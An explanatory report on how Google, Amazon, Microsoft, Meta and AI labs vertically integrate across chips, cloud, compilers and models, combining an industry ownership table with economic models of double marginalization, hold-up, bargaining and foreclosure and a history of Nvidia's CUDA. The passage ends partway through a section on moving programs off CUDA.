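# How Established Technology Firms Defend Themselves in AI by Owning Chips, Cloud and Software

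## The layers of the AI business and who owns them

Vertical integration means one firm controls successive stages of production. In artificial intelligence (AI), the stages run from chip design, through data centres and software, to the models and the products people use. Over roughly a decade, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have moved into more of these stages. They once only bought chips, but now also design them and write the matching software. These firms are incumbents, meaning they have large established businesses that a new technology could take away. Much of their chip work was also a response to dependence on one supplier, Nvidia.

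Several firms can now build models of comparable quality. The profit might go to whichever firm has the best model at the time, or to the owners of what every model needs, such as computing power and a way to reach customers. The incumbents have bet heavily on owning those inputs, though most of them train models too.

### One request, from the screen to the factory

When someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease, the question goes first to a **product**, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini app. The product stores the user's account and earlier conversation, adds instructions and perhaps search results to the question, and displays the answer. Companies make money at this layer from subscriptions and advertising.

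The product runs on a **model**, a very large set of numbers (its weights) used to predict what comes next in a text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole question together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). A product often uses more than one model. To measure the energy used by a Gemini request, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, had to include the supporting models that score, rank, classify and route prompts.

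A **cloud service** rents out the machines that AI models run on. It assigns each request to a machine, keeps spare capacity for surges and bills customers. The companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and have no broad cloud platform. Customers tend to stay with their cloud provider because switching can be difficult and costly (Equitable Growth, *The AI Technology Stack*, 2025).

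The next layer is the **compiler and libraries**. Engineers write a model as general mathematics, and the compiler translates it into instructions the chip can execute. Libraries supply ready-made routines for common operations. Google uses a compiler named XLA and a system named Pathways for much of this work. Nvidia's counterpart is CUDA, its software for programming its own chips, and programmers have built a great deal of AI code on it. Serving software at this level also groups many users' requests to keep the chips busy, saves intermediate results to avoid repeating work, and uses a small draft model to propose tokens for the large one to check. Elsworth and colleagues credit software efficiency with a 33-fold fall in the energy of a median Gemini text prompt over one year. This is Google's measurement of its own systems, but it gives some idea of how much efficiency can improve without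 changing how the chips are made.

The request also needs **servers and a network**. It arrives at the edge of Google's network, and the data-centre network carries it to a computer with one tray of ordinary processors and memory and one or more trays of AI chips. Cooling and power equipment run around the clock, and idle machines are kept ready in case others fail. Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt at about 0.10 watt-hours when counting mainly the working AI chips, and at 0.24 watt-hours on their full measure. The full measure is higher because it includes the equipment around the chips, and because chips are used less fully in daily service than in tests.

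AI models run on **accelerators**, chips built to do the models' calculations quickly. Most of those calculations are multiplications of large grids of numbers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor supply it with the model's weights. During decoding, the chip has to fetch weights again for each new token, so memory speed can matter as much as arithmetic speed.

The **foundry and the memory makers** are at the far end. A foundry makes chips that other firms design, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones used in AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

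The number of layers is partly a matter of convention. A policy brief from SUERF, a European finance and economics forum, counts five. The direction of supply is more useful than the number of layers. A supplier is upstream of the firms that depend on it, and those firms are downstream. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that one company can be both upstream and downstream, since a cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications.

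### Training, inference and two kinds of accelerator

Answering the lease question is an example of inference, which means running a finished model to respond to a request. Training comes earlier and builds the model from data. The system predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Training a leading model occupies thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging results, so it depends heavily on the network between them. Inference is easier to split into separate jobs, and the priorities are the delay a user notices and the cost of each answer.

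In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and development and an estimated less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A lab like that would still depend on someone else's hardware for most of its work if its own chip handled only inference.

Accelerators divide into GPUs and custom chips. A GPU (graphics processing unit) can run almost any program that splits into many similar calculations, and Nvidia's are the most widely used. A custom chip is an accelerator that a cloud company or AI lab designs for its own needs, such as Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The designer gives up some flexibility to devote more of the silicon to the operations its models use most. It also has to write a compiler, and it risks models changing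 after it has fixed the design. The distinction has blurred because GPUs now also contain units dedicated to matrix arithmetic, and cloud companies have begun to offer their custom chips to outsiders.

Google's eighth-generation TPU now comes in separate versions for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i), according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled its first accelerator, Jalapeño, which is designed only for inference. OpenAI described the step as extending its platform "from products to models and now to chips".

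### Designing a chip is different from making one

Jalapeño also shows that a chip's owner may do little of the work of producing it. OpenAI worked on the processor with Broadcom, an American chip company, and Celestica, a systems integrator, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026) that TSMC manufactures it.

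A chip designer decides what calculations the chip will perform, how much memory it will have and how it will connect to other chips. A partner such as Broadcom or Marvell often turns that plan into a physical layout and contributes specialised circuits, such as those that move data on and off the chip. The foundry then prints the layout onto silicon, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes at the most advanced level. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. Even Google, which has designed its own AI chips the longest, co-designs its TPUs with Broadcom. Firms described as integrated are therefore only partly so. They still depend on TSMC and on memory makers, which limits how much independence they gain from owning a design.

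Buyers have less choice of supplier for accelerators, memory and packaging than for models and cloud infrastructure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. In figures gathered in July 2026, use of leading models scored about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine such firms, and cloud infrastructure scored 1,410, or about seven. High-bandwidth memory scored 4,174, or between two and three firms. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has roughly 90% of the market, scored 8,100. For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%.

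If profit follows scarcity, then by these numbers the accelerator layer and the layers upstream of it are better placed to profit than the cloud. On this index, the cloud market is much closer to the model market than to the packaging market.

The model figure needs some caution because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many competing models. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for about two thirds of activity on OpenRouter. In January 2025, Equitable Growth saw a model market that tended toward concentration, with a few firms controlling training data and computing resources. The cloud figure covers cloud infrastructure in general, so it is only a stand-in for control of AI computing. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that concentration alone does not establish market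 power.

### Who owns what

The table is current as of early December 2026. Under accelerators, "designs" means the firm has its own chip design, usually developed with outside help. Every firm listed relies on others to manufacture its chips. The compiler has no separate column because a firm that designs an accelerator must also provide software for it.

| Firm | Products | Models | Data centres and cloud | Accelerators |
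|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns (Search, Gemini app) | Owns (Gemini); buys some from Anthropic | Owns; rents out capacity | Designs TPUs; buys GPUs |
| Amazon | Owns (online shop, Alexa) | Owns some; buys some from Anthropic | Owns; rents out capacity | Designs Trainium; buys GPUs |
| Microsoft | Owns (Office, Windows) | Owns some; buys from OpenAI and Anthropic | Owns; rents out capacity; rents some from neoclouds | Designs Maia; buys GPUs |
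| Meta | Owns (Facebook, Instagram) | Owns | Owns; rents some | Designs MTIA; buys GPUs |
| Apple | Owns (iPhone, Mac) | Owns some; buys some | Owns some; rents some | Designs its own, mainly for devices |
| Nvidia | Sells mainly to businesses | Owns | Mostly rents | Designs GPUs |
| OpenAI | Owns (ChatGPT) | Owns | Mostly rents | Designs Jalapeño; mostly rents others |
| Anthropic | Owns (Claude) | Owns | Mostly rents; now leasing its own systems | Rents or leases TPUs, Trainium and GPUs |

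Some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who controls the world's AI chips. Epoch credits rented computing to the cloud company, not to the lab using it. The entries on renting by Meta and Microsoft are based on its account from earlier in 2026. Meta had no cloud division and rented from Google and CoreWeave, while Microsoft rented capacity from neoclouds and then rented it to its own customers.

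The chip layer has changed quickly, and firms that design their own chips seldom stop buying from others. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) places Microsoft at a much earlier stage in custom chips than its main hyperscale rivals, though its Maia 200 has come into wider use. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also back AMD's GPUs, the main competitors to Nvidia's. Parekh reports that OpenAI also plans to buy Google's TPUs, although it is one of Nvidia's most valuable customers and has its own chip due for deployment by the end of the year.

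Anthropic has been the most deliberate in spreading its work across suppliers. It says that training and running Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs lets it match each job to the chip that suits it. It has since added AMD chips. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the rocket company SpaceX, and has spent years building software that allocates work among them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Around the end of September 2026, it also began signing leases for a programme named Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and manage the buildings while Anthropic leases the computing inside.

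The table shows the reason for that programme. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it rents from them.

### What the incumbents are defending

A strategy is defensive when a firm spends money to keep earnings it already has. For such a firm, an AI feature that brings in no new money can still be worth building if customers would leave without it. A start-up has no existing business to protect, so it has to justify the same feature by what the feature earns.

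**Google** is protecting its search advertising. It sells space beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could remove the reason to visit the results page. Google has responded by putting AI answers into Search itself. Britain's competition authority evidently regards these answers as part of the same business, because its 2025 ruling that Google holds an entrenched position in search also covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to an entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset.

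**Amazon** has an established cloud business to protect. Existing customers find it hard to leave, but a company choosing where to run a new AI system can go wherever the models or chips are better. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* reported that Amazon had lagged in both chips and models, and had just introduced a faster system for running AI applications and an open-weight model. **Microsoft** also has a cloud business to protect, as well as office software that it sells largely by the user. An AI assistant that drafts documents and fills in spreadsheets could make customers less dependent on those programs.

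**Meta** makes most of its money from advertising in its social feeds. Without a cloud business, it has to recover the cost of its accelerators mostly through its own products. **Apple** sells devices, and the danger is that people will come to care about another company's assistant and see the phone only as a way to reach it. Apple has taken a different route from the hyperscalers by designing the chips in its devices and buying models from other companies where its own fall short.

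It is hard to tell how much of the hyperscalers' computing is defensive. Epoch AI divides it into renting to outside customers, running internal AI labs, and improving existing products, but says the relative size of these uses is unclear. Improving existing products does more than defend them, since Google and Meta both attribute recent growth in advertising to better AI. Renting to outside customers protects the cloud companies in a different way. *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (TechTalks, 2026) recounts how they used their computing capacity to attract AI labs and took stakes in some of them. Amazon can therefore earn money when a customer prefers Claude to Amazon's own models, provided that Claude is running in Amazon's data centres.

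## Economic arguments for and against making what you could buy

A company that needs AI chips can buy them, rent machines that contain them, or pay for a design of its own. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI, in cases such as car bodies, canals and soft-drink bottling. They found several reasons for a firm to make an input itself, each of which depends on conditions that may or may not hold for chips and data centres.

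### Two markups on one product

A supplier with market power charges more than its costs. If its customer has market power too, the customer adds a second markup, and the final price is higher than a single monopolist would charge. Economists usually credit this point to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), which argued that vertical integration should not be illegal in itself. Linnemer's *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) notes that Spengler gave a numerical example but no formal proof, and traces the idea to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In 1838 Cournot considered brass, which takes copper and zinc in fixed proportions. A single monopolist selling both metals would charge less than two monopolists selling one each, and would earn more than the two combined.

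Suppose customers buy Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs the supplier 20 to make. An integrated firm's profit is (P − 20)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 60. At that price it sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

If the firm is split into a supplier and a buyer, the buyer pays a wholesale price W. Its most profitable retail price is halfway between W and 100, so it orders (100 − W)/2 units. The supplier knows this and sets W at 60, which maximises its profit of (W − 20)(100 − W)/2. The retail price rises to 80 and only 20 units sell. The supplier makes 800 and the buyer 400, or 1,200 together. The loss grows with a third firm in the chain, as when a chip company sells to a cloud company that rents to an AI lab.

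| Who sets prices | Final price | Units sold | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Supplier, then buyer | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Three firms in sequence | 90 | 10 | 700 |

Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, argue that the double-marginalization argument for integration has had too much influence on competition policy. The textbook result assumes a monopolist at both stages. If suppliers compete hard, there is no supplier markup to remove. The result also assumes that the buyer needs a fixed amount of the input for each unit it sells. When chips are expensive, a cloud company can manage with somewhat fewer, for instance by paying engineers to make its software run faster, so it gains less from integrating.

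A better contract can also achieve the same gain as a merger. In the example, the supplier could charge 20 per unit plus a fixed fee of, say, 1,000. The buyer would then set the retail price at 60 and keep 600, and both firms would be better off than before. Even a merger produces the gain only if one division supplies the next at cost. Kwoka and Slade cite a study of American television in which integrated divisions valued each dollar of a sister division's profit at only 79 cents.

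Cloud companies have paid for substitutes for Nvidia's chips rather than buying Nvidia, so their case differs from the textbook one. Even if making the input itself cost the buyer in the example 40 a unit, twice the supplier's cost, it would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900 instead of 400. But a cloud company seldom gets its chips at production cost, because the design partner, the foundry and the memory makers all charge markups. A custom chip removes one markup from the chain and leaves those in place.

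Removing a markup helps because more units sell at a lower price, but it saves no silicon or electricity. Kwoka and Slade would give more weight to savings in real resources, such as those from coordinating successive stages of production. In AI, that would mean designing the chip, compiler and model to suit one another.

### Hold-up and the gaps in contracts

Problems can also arise after two firms come to depend on each other. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, calls an asset specific when it is worth significantly more within one business relationship than outside it. In 1919 the American company Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. Once the plants existed, General Motors could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher cut its prices, which economists call a hold-up. To prevent this, General Motors promised to buy all its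 closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a price based on Fisher's costs.

The contract then created the opposite problem. In 1922 General Motors wanted smaller body plants beside its assembly plants, which the contract did not provide for. Fisher resisted, and General Motors, which could not go to another supplier, paid half of the extra capital. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned a higher return on its own money. General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher and bought the rest in 1926.

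Williamson (2009), in the Nobel prize lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, argues that, as a general rule, ownership becomes more attractive than a contract as assets become more specific to the transaction. Every complex contract has gaps because people cannot foresee everything. These gaps do little harm when the asset is generic, because either side can find another partner. When the asset is more specific, the two sides depend on each other more, and a large unexpected change can leave them fighting over terms when they need to adapt.

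Only some AI computing is generic in this sense. A GPU can readily go to another customer, but years of code written in CUDA are worth much less on another company's chip, and so is a building fitted out for one supplier's racks. A cloud company that has made those investments has reason to worry about what the supplier will charge for the next generation of chips. Designing its own chip reduces that exposure. The company must then write a compiler and libraries that are useless on anyone else's hardware, but no outside supplier can exploit that investment.

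Some economists doubt that hold-up explains much integration. Ronald Coase, who founded this line of research, argued that firms usually treat each other fairly because they want future business, and that contracts can handle the rest. Klein agrees that reputation and contracts work most of the time, but argues that events sometimes arise that neither can cover. Firms do integrate more often when their investments are more specific, which gives Klein's view some support.

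Buying a selfish supplier can turn it into a selfish employee, but ownership also changes who makes some decisions. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that the owner of an asset decides everything the contract leaves open. In its example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of books from a printer and then wants a second run. If the contract doesn't cover this, whoever owns the press decides. A printer that owns the press can charge more for agreeing.

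In their formal model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, then bargain over how to use the assets. Each manager receives the no-deal payoff plus half of the gain from a deal. When deciding how much to invest, each therefore gives half the weight to what would happen if talks failed, even though they never do. If one manager owns both firms, that manager's no-deal position improves and the other's worsens. Under the model's main assumptions, the owner then invests too much and the other manager too little, while managers of separately owned firms both invest moderately.

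So the choice depends on whether the buyer's or the supplier's effort adds more to the chip's value. Integration makes sense when that value comes mainly from the buyer's knowledge of its own models and traffic, but the buyer does better to leave the supplier independent when it comes mainly from the supplier's engineering.

### A chip as a bargaining tool

A firm can gain from its own chip while continuing to buy someone else's. Its outside option is what it could do if talks with the supplier failed. Let V be the value of a GPU to the buyer, c the seller's cost of making it, and O the value the buyer would get from its outside option, after paying for it. A deal then creates V − O − c more than no deal does. If the two sides split that gain equally, as Grossman and Hart assume,

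price = c + (V − O − c)/2.

Suppose a GPU is worth $50,000 to the buyer (V = 50) and costs the seller $8,000 (c = 8). A buyer with no alternative (O = 0) pays $29,000, which is the seller's cost plus half of the $42,000 gain from the deal. If the buyer's own chip would give it a value of $20,000 (O = 20), the gain falls to $22,000 and the price to $19,000. That saves the buyer $1 billion on an order of 100,000 GPUs, so a custom chip can pay for itself even if the company makes very few.

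The threat lowers the price much only if the buyer's own chip could replace a large enough share of the order. If it could replace only one GPU in ten, the average outside option would be 2 and the price would fall only to 28. Software matters here as much as silicon, because a chip that cannot run the buyer's main models cannot replace any of the GPUs.

The seller may also have an alternative. Suppose chips are scarce and another customer would pay 25 for each one. The seller will not accept less than that, so 25 replaces 8 in the formula. A buyer whose outside option is worth 20 then pays 27.5 instead of 19. A custom chip still lowers the price its owner pays during a shortage, but the price is higher to begin with.

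The equal split is open to question. The formula assumes the buyer receives O while the two sides are still negotiating. In some other bargaining models, the buyer gets O only by walking away for good, and O then affects the price only if it exceeds what the buyer would have received anyway. Here the buyer with no alternative was already getting 50 − 29 = 21, so an option worth 20 would not change the price. A chip already running in the buyer's data centres therefore has more bargaining value than one that is only planned.

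### When the design cost pays for itself

The other way a firm can recover the cost of designing a chip is to use the chip itself instead of buying GPUs. In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $30,000, while a custom chip costs $12,000 and does 60% as much work. Matching one GPU then takes 1.67 custom chips, which cost $20,000. The firm saves $10,000 for each GPU it replaces, so it recovers a $1 billion design cost after replacing 100,000 GPUs with about 167,000 custom chips.

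The total cost of ownership includes both the purchase price and the cost of running a chip over its whole life. Suppose each GPU or custom chip also needs $15,000 of electricity and building space. The total is then $45,000 for a GPU and $27,000 for a custom chip. Since a custom chip does only 0.6 times the work of a GPU, matching one GPU costs $27,000 ÷ 0.6, which is also $45,000. Custom chips therefore save nothing, and the company can't recover the design cost however many it makes.

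| Relative performance of the custom chip | Power and building cost per custom chip | Saving per GPU replaced | GPUs replaced to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Left out for both chips | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | $15,000 | $0 | Never |
| 70% | $15,000 | about $6,400 | about 156,000 |
| 60% | $9,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 |

In the lower three rows, the GPU's power and building cost is $15,000. The chip in the last row is slower, but it also uses less power and space in proportion to the work it does. Its power and building costs for the same work therefore match the GPU's, which restores the original saving. A low price per chip is thus a poor guide to whether a custom design pays. The useful measure is work done per dollar of total cost, or possibly work done per watt in a data centre short of electricity.

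The calculation also assumes the GPU's price stays at $30,000. If the supplier cut it to $20,000 to keep the order, the custom chip would save nothing, even before counting power and buildings. But the firm would pay $10,000 less for every GPU it bought, so a project that looked like a failure on its own accounts could still have been worth the money. This makes custom-chip programmes hard to judge from outside, and lets managers defend a failed one by claiming it lowered GPU prices.

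### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

The arguments so far, which concern the cost of an input, explain why a cloud company might want its own chip, but not why owning chips and data centres should matter more than having the best model. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) provides the main theoretical basis for that claim by explaining why inventors so often earn little from their inventions. Making money from an invention also takes things such as factories, distribution and customers, which Teece calls complementary assets. When an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to the owners of those assets.

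Teece's revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later shared the 1979 Nobel prize for the invention. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and maintained medical equipment and could copy the machine's essential features. EMI lost its market lead within six years and left the business two years later. Its losses on scanners had forced it into a takeover in 1979.

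How far the argument applies depends on how well patents, secrecy or technical difficulty protect the invention, and on whether the complementary assets are generic or specialised. Ordinary factory equipment for running shoes is generic, and an inventor can hire it from many suppliers. An asset is specialised if the invention depends on it, if it depends on the invention, or both. Container shipping, for example, depends on trucks more than trucking depends on containers, because a truck can switch to other cargo cheaply. Teece expects the owner of a scarce specialised asset to do best when the invention is easy to imitate. Owners with an airtight monopoly over such an asset could conceivably take all the profit.

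In AI, the model is the invention, and computing capacity and access to customers are the complementary assets. If several labs can match a new model within months, none can charge much for it, but all of them need chips, electricity and users. An incumbent that already has these can charge whichever lab is ahead for them. It can also build its own model that is good enough for its existing customers. This reasoning supports ranking the lower layers above any single model.

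The argument would fail for AI if models became hard to copy. A lab could keep its methods secret, or use its best unreleased model to build the next one, so that its lead grew over time. The argument would also fail if computing became a generic input. If many clouds competed to serve any lab, and software let the lab move its work between chips, the owner of a data centre would earn only an ordinary return. A lab with enough money could instead buy or build the assets before its rivals caught up. Teece recommends this when an asset is critical, or taking a minority stake when cash is short.

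Teece argues that complementary assets matter little while a product's basic design is unsettled, because nobody yet knows which specialised equipment to build. If a new kind of model needed different hardware, today's chips could lose much of their value. Even if the theory holds for AI, it might not favour the cloud companies. The scarce asset could be TSMC's packaging lines or high-bandwidth memory, in which case the cloud companies would have to pay its owner like everyone else. Checking whether profits have followed the theory requires looking at the companies' accounts.

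Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, also find that the upstream firm gains when computing costs fall. Their formal model assumes one provider that owns both the AI model and the computers, and two competing firms that build applications on the AI model. These firms clean their own data, pay the provider to fine-tune the AI model (train it further) on that data, and pay again each time customers use the result. Lower computing costs also benefit consumers, but may reduce the application firms' profits.

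The policy results depend on those costs. Measures that increase price competition between the application firms help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, lower prices leave the firms too little reason to improve their products. Computing subsidies help consumers only when those costs are low. Measures that increase competition on quality always help consumers, and they raise the provider's profit while lowering the application firms' profit.

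This result fits the idea that profit goes to the owner of what everyone needs, but it follows largely from the assumption that there is only one provider. Application firms can now choose among several comparable AI models, and competition might force providers to pass on lower costs. The economic model is more informative about a market in which one company already controls the upstream layer.

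### The cost of being tied to your own product

A firm that makes its own input has a reason to keep using it after something better appears. Designing a chip commits a firm for years, whereas a firm that buys chips can choose a different one in its next order.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse this trade-off for models and applications. An established developer licenses its model to a deployer, a firm that adapts it for users, and a rival model arrives in the second period. The developer chooses a high or low licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and tooling it publishes. Openness makes adaptation cheaper right away but also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. The deployer also gains experience from using the first model that is useful only with that model.

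When learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, shares information fully and lets the deployer leave. As learning gets stronger, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile. The developer first holds back information to make leaving harder, and later cuts its fee so that the deployer builds up more experience. A law that forces full openness can therefore backfire, because the developer can no longer keep its customer and stops offering the low fee.

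Integration removes the licence fee, but in the main version of the paper's model it also commits the merged firm to its own AI model in both periods. With the paper's illustrative values and no learning, the two firms would make a joint profit of about 43 if they stayed separate and 31 if they merged. Merging doubles adaptation work in the first period because the fee is gone. In the second period, when a separate deployer would have switched to the rival, merging cuts adaptation work to less than half of what it would have been. Integration raises joint profit only when learning is stronger than about 0.12 on the paper's scale. Consumers also gain from integration only when learning is strong enough, but the threshold is different.

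Switching looks especially good in the main version of Xu and colleagues' analysis because it assumes that what the established developer publishes makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt but gives no similar second-period benefit to a deployer that stays. Xu and colleagues also assume that the underlying models are equally capable, so their result does not cover cases where one lab is far ahead.

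The economic model does not cover chips, but the comparison is natural. The licence fee corresponds to a chip supplier's markup, and the deployer's experience corresponds to the compiler and know-how built up around one chip design. A cloud company with years of software for its own chip loses more by switching than one that has just started. An extension also lets the merged firm use the rival's model for some of its work, which makes society better off than a complete tie does. Hyperscalers that design chips and still buy GPUs keep some of that freedom, but must support two sets of software.

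### Captive suppliers and small volumes

An independent chip company loses sales if its next product is poor, but an in-house team can usually count on at least one customer. When General Motors took full control of Fisher Body, it ended the hold-ups but also weakened Fisher's incentive to earn a profit. Klein suggests the two companies did not merge fully in 1919 because a merger would have weakened that incentive. A parent company might promise to leave its new division alone, but Grossman and Hart point out that such a promise is hard to keep, because ownership carries the rights that nobody could write down in advance, and no contract can stop the owner from using them.

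Competition inside the firm can restore some of the market pressure on an in-house chip. A cloud company that offers customers both its own chip and Nvidia's will soon find out which one they prefer. This works only if managers are willing to let the in-house chip lose business to Nvidia's. A company that orders its own teams to use its chip learns much less about whether they would have chosen it.

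In-house chip design is realistic mainly for firms whose own demand is very large, because the design cost is spread over the chips they make. A $1 billion design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000, and $500 if it makes two million. A supplier that sells to the whole industry can spread its costs over all its customers' orders. Software suppliers can do the same, and having more users also means more people find and fix faults.

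Teece argues that complete integration is usually unnecessary and too expensive, since even a personal computer draws on more technologies than one company can keep up with. If a component is generic and available from several suppliers, buying it under contract is cheaper and less risky than making it.

### When separate specialists win

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), the management scholar Clayton Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor gave a different reason to expect integrated firms to lose their advantage over time. They argued that integration works best while a product is not yet good enough for its customers, because engineers can get more performance by designing the parts together, whereas a standard connection between parts forces compromises. Once most customers have all the performance they can use, they care more about price, convenience and choice, and specialists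 who make interchangeable parts can beat the integrated firm. Specialists can do this only if buyers and sellers can specify and measure what matters where the parts meet, and predict how the parts will behave together.

Christensen and Raynor expected profit to move to whichever part still limited the performance of the whole product. Their standard example is the IBM personal computer, for which IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. In the 1980s, Teece used the same computer to show how a large company could succeed with a modest technical advance. But IBM's brand and sales force were valuable only while they were the scarce parts. Much of the profit later went to Intel and Microsoft, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005.

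AI does not yet look like a fully modular industry. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity, and that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another provider. But they were studying who can put things right when AI causes harm, and did not measure switching costs. Services like OpenRouter suggest that models are already nearly interchangeable for simpler uses. The connection between a model and a chip is much less standardized, because performance depends heavily on software tuned to the hardware.

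This theory can count for or against the incumbents. If a shortage of computing power limits AI, profit should go to those who supply it. If customers can get plenty of computing power but still find the models unreliable, the best model is the scarce part, and owning the layers beneath it matters less.

### Selling to your own rivals

An integrated firm can make up for small volumes by selling its chips or computing to outsiders, but many of the likely customers compete with it, so it may have a reason to foreclose them. Foreclosure means using control of an input to shut out or weaken rivals, by refusing to supply them or by charging them more. Suppose a cloud company earns 10 on each unit of computing it sells to a rival AI lab. If it raises its price and the lab buys one unit less, the company loses 10. But if 40% of the users the lab loses switch to the cloud company's own chatbot, which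 would earn 30 per unit of computing, the company gains 12. Raising the price is then worthwhile, but it would not be for a cloud company without a chatbot.

The incentive is weaker if the lab can easily move to another cloud, or if its users would switch to some third product instead. Kwoka and Slade add that regulators should not calculate the harm from foreclosure and the benefit from removing a double markup separately and then subtract one from the other, because each affects the size of the other. Hart and Tirole's (1990) model leaves out the double markup. Its firms can write any pricing contracts they like, and they integrate because common ownership removes their conflicts over prices and whom to trade with. An owner can enforce profit sharing more easily than a partner can, since an independent company may hide some of its earnings.

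Customers can lose even when a firm sells both its own product and a rival's. Kwoka and Slade describe a bottler that fills bottles for both Coca-Cola and Dr Pepper. After merging with Coca-Cola, the bottler has a reason to raise the price of Dr Pepper and push drinkers towards Coca-Cola, on which it now earns more. The price of both drinks can rise. A cloud company that rents out its own chips alongside Nvidia's is in a similar position, so cheaper custom chips would not guarantee that its customers pay less overall.

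O'Brien (2008) argues in *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints* that newer models of foreclosure mostly prove that a harmful outcome is possible, with little discussion of when to expect it in practice, so a lawyer or lobbyist can pick whichever model suits the case. A customer signing a contract for several years of computing still has to take the possibility of foreclosure seriously. It may prefer a supplier that does not compete with it, or split its orders among several suppliers. Either choice reduces the volume an integrated firm can count on to recover its design costs.

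## 2006 to 2022: Nvidia's software lead and the first custom chips

Nvidia became the main supplier of AI chips through a product it first sold to video-game players. In November 2006 it introduced the GeForce 8800 graphics processors, on cards that cost $449 and $599. The Associated Press, in *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006), reported that the company was aiming at "hardcore gamers" at first but that the chips could also handle calculations unrelated to graphics. The software for those calculations was called CUDA.

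Until then, scientists who wanted to calculate on a GPU had to present the problem as a drawing task, for instance by storing numbers as the colours of pixels. CUDA let programmers write in a version of C, a language many of them already knew. Nvidia (2006) promised that CUDA would solve complex problems up to 100 times faster than traditional methods. Nvidia (2007) released a public test version the following February, suggesting uses such as oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. The production version, CUDA 1.0, followed when Nvidia launched Tesla, a range of GPU products for data centres and scientific workstations.

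Neural networks turned out to suit GPUs well because they repeat the same multiplication across huge numbers of values. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia gaming cards in five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per photograph, AlexNet misidentified 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky had written the GPU code in CUDA, and other researchers who wanted similar results started with the same kind of card and the same language.

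Nvidia then made it easier to use CUDA without learning it. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of optimized routines for neural networks. Frameworks, the toolkits in which researchers describe their models, called these routines automatically. A student could write a few lines of Python and get most of the speed of an expert's CUDA code, as long as the computer had an Nvidia card. Framework developers tested on Nvidia cards first because their users had them, and new users bought them because the frameworks worked on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reported in *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution* that the number of developers using GPUs for deep learning had grown 25-fold in two years. He had an interest in giving a large number, but other chip companies had no comparable figure to report.

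### What it takes to move a program off CUDA

A CUDA program combines ordinary code for the main processor with kernels, short functions that the GPU runs in thousands of copies at once. If the program adds two lists of a million numbers, for example, each copy (called a thread) adds one pair.

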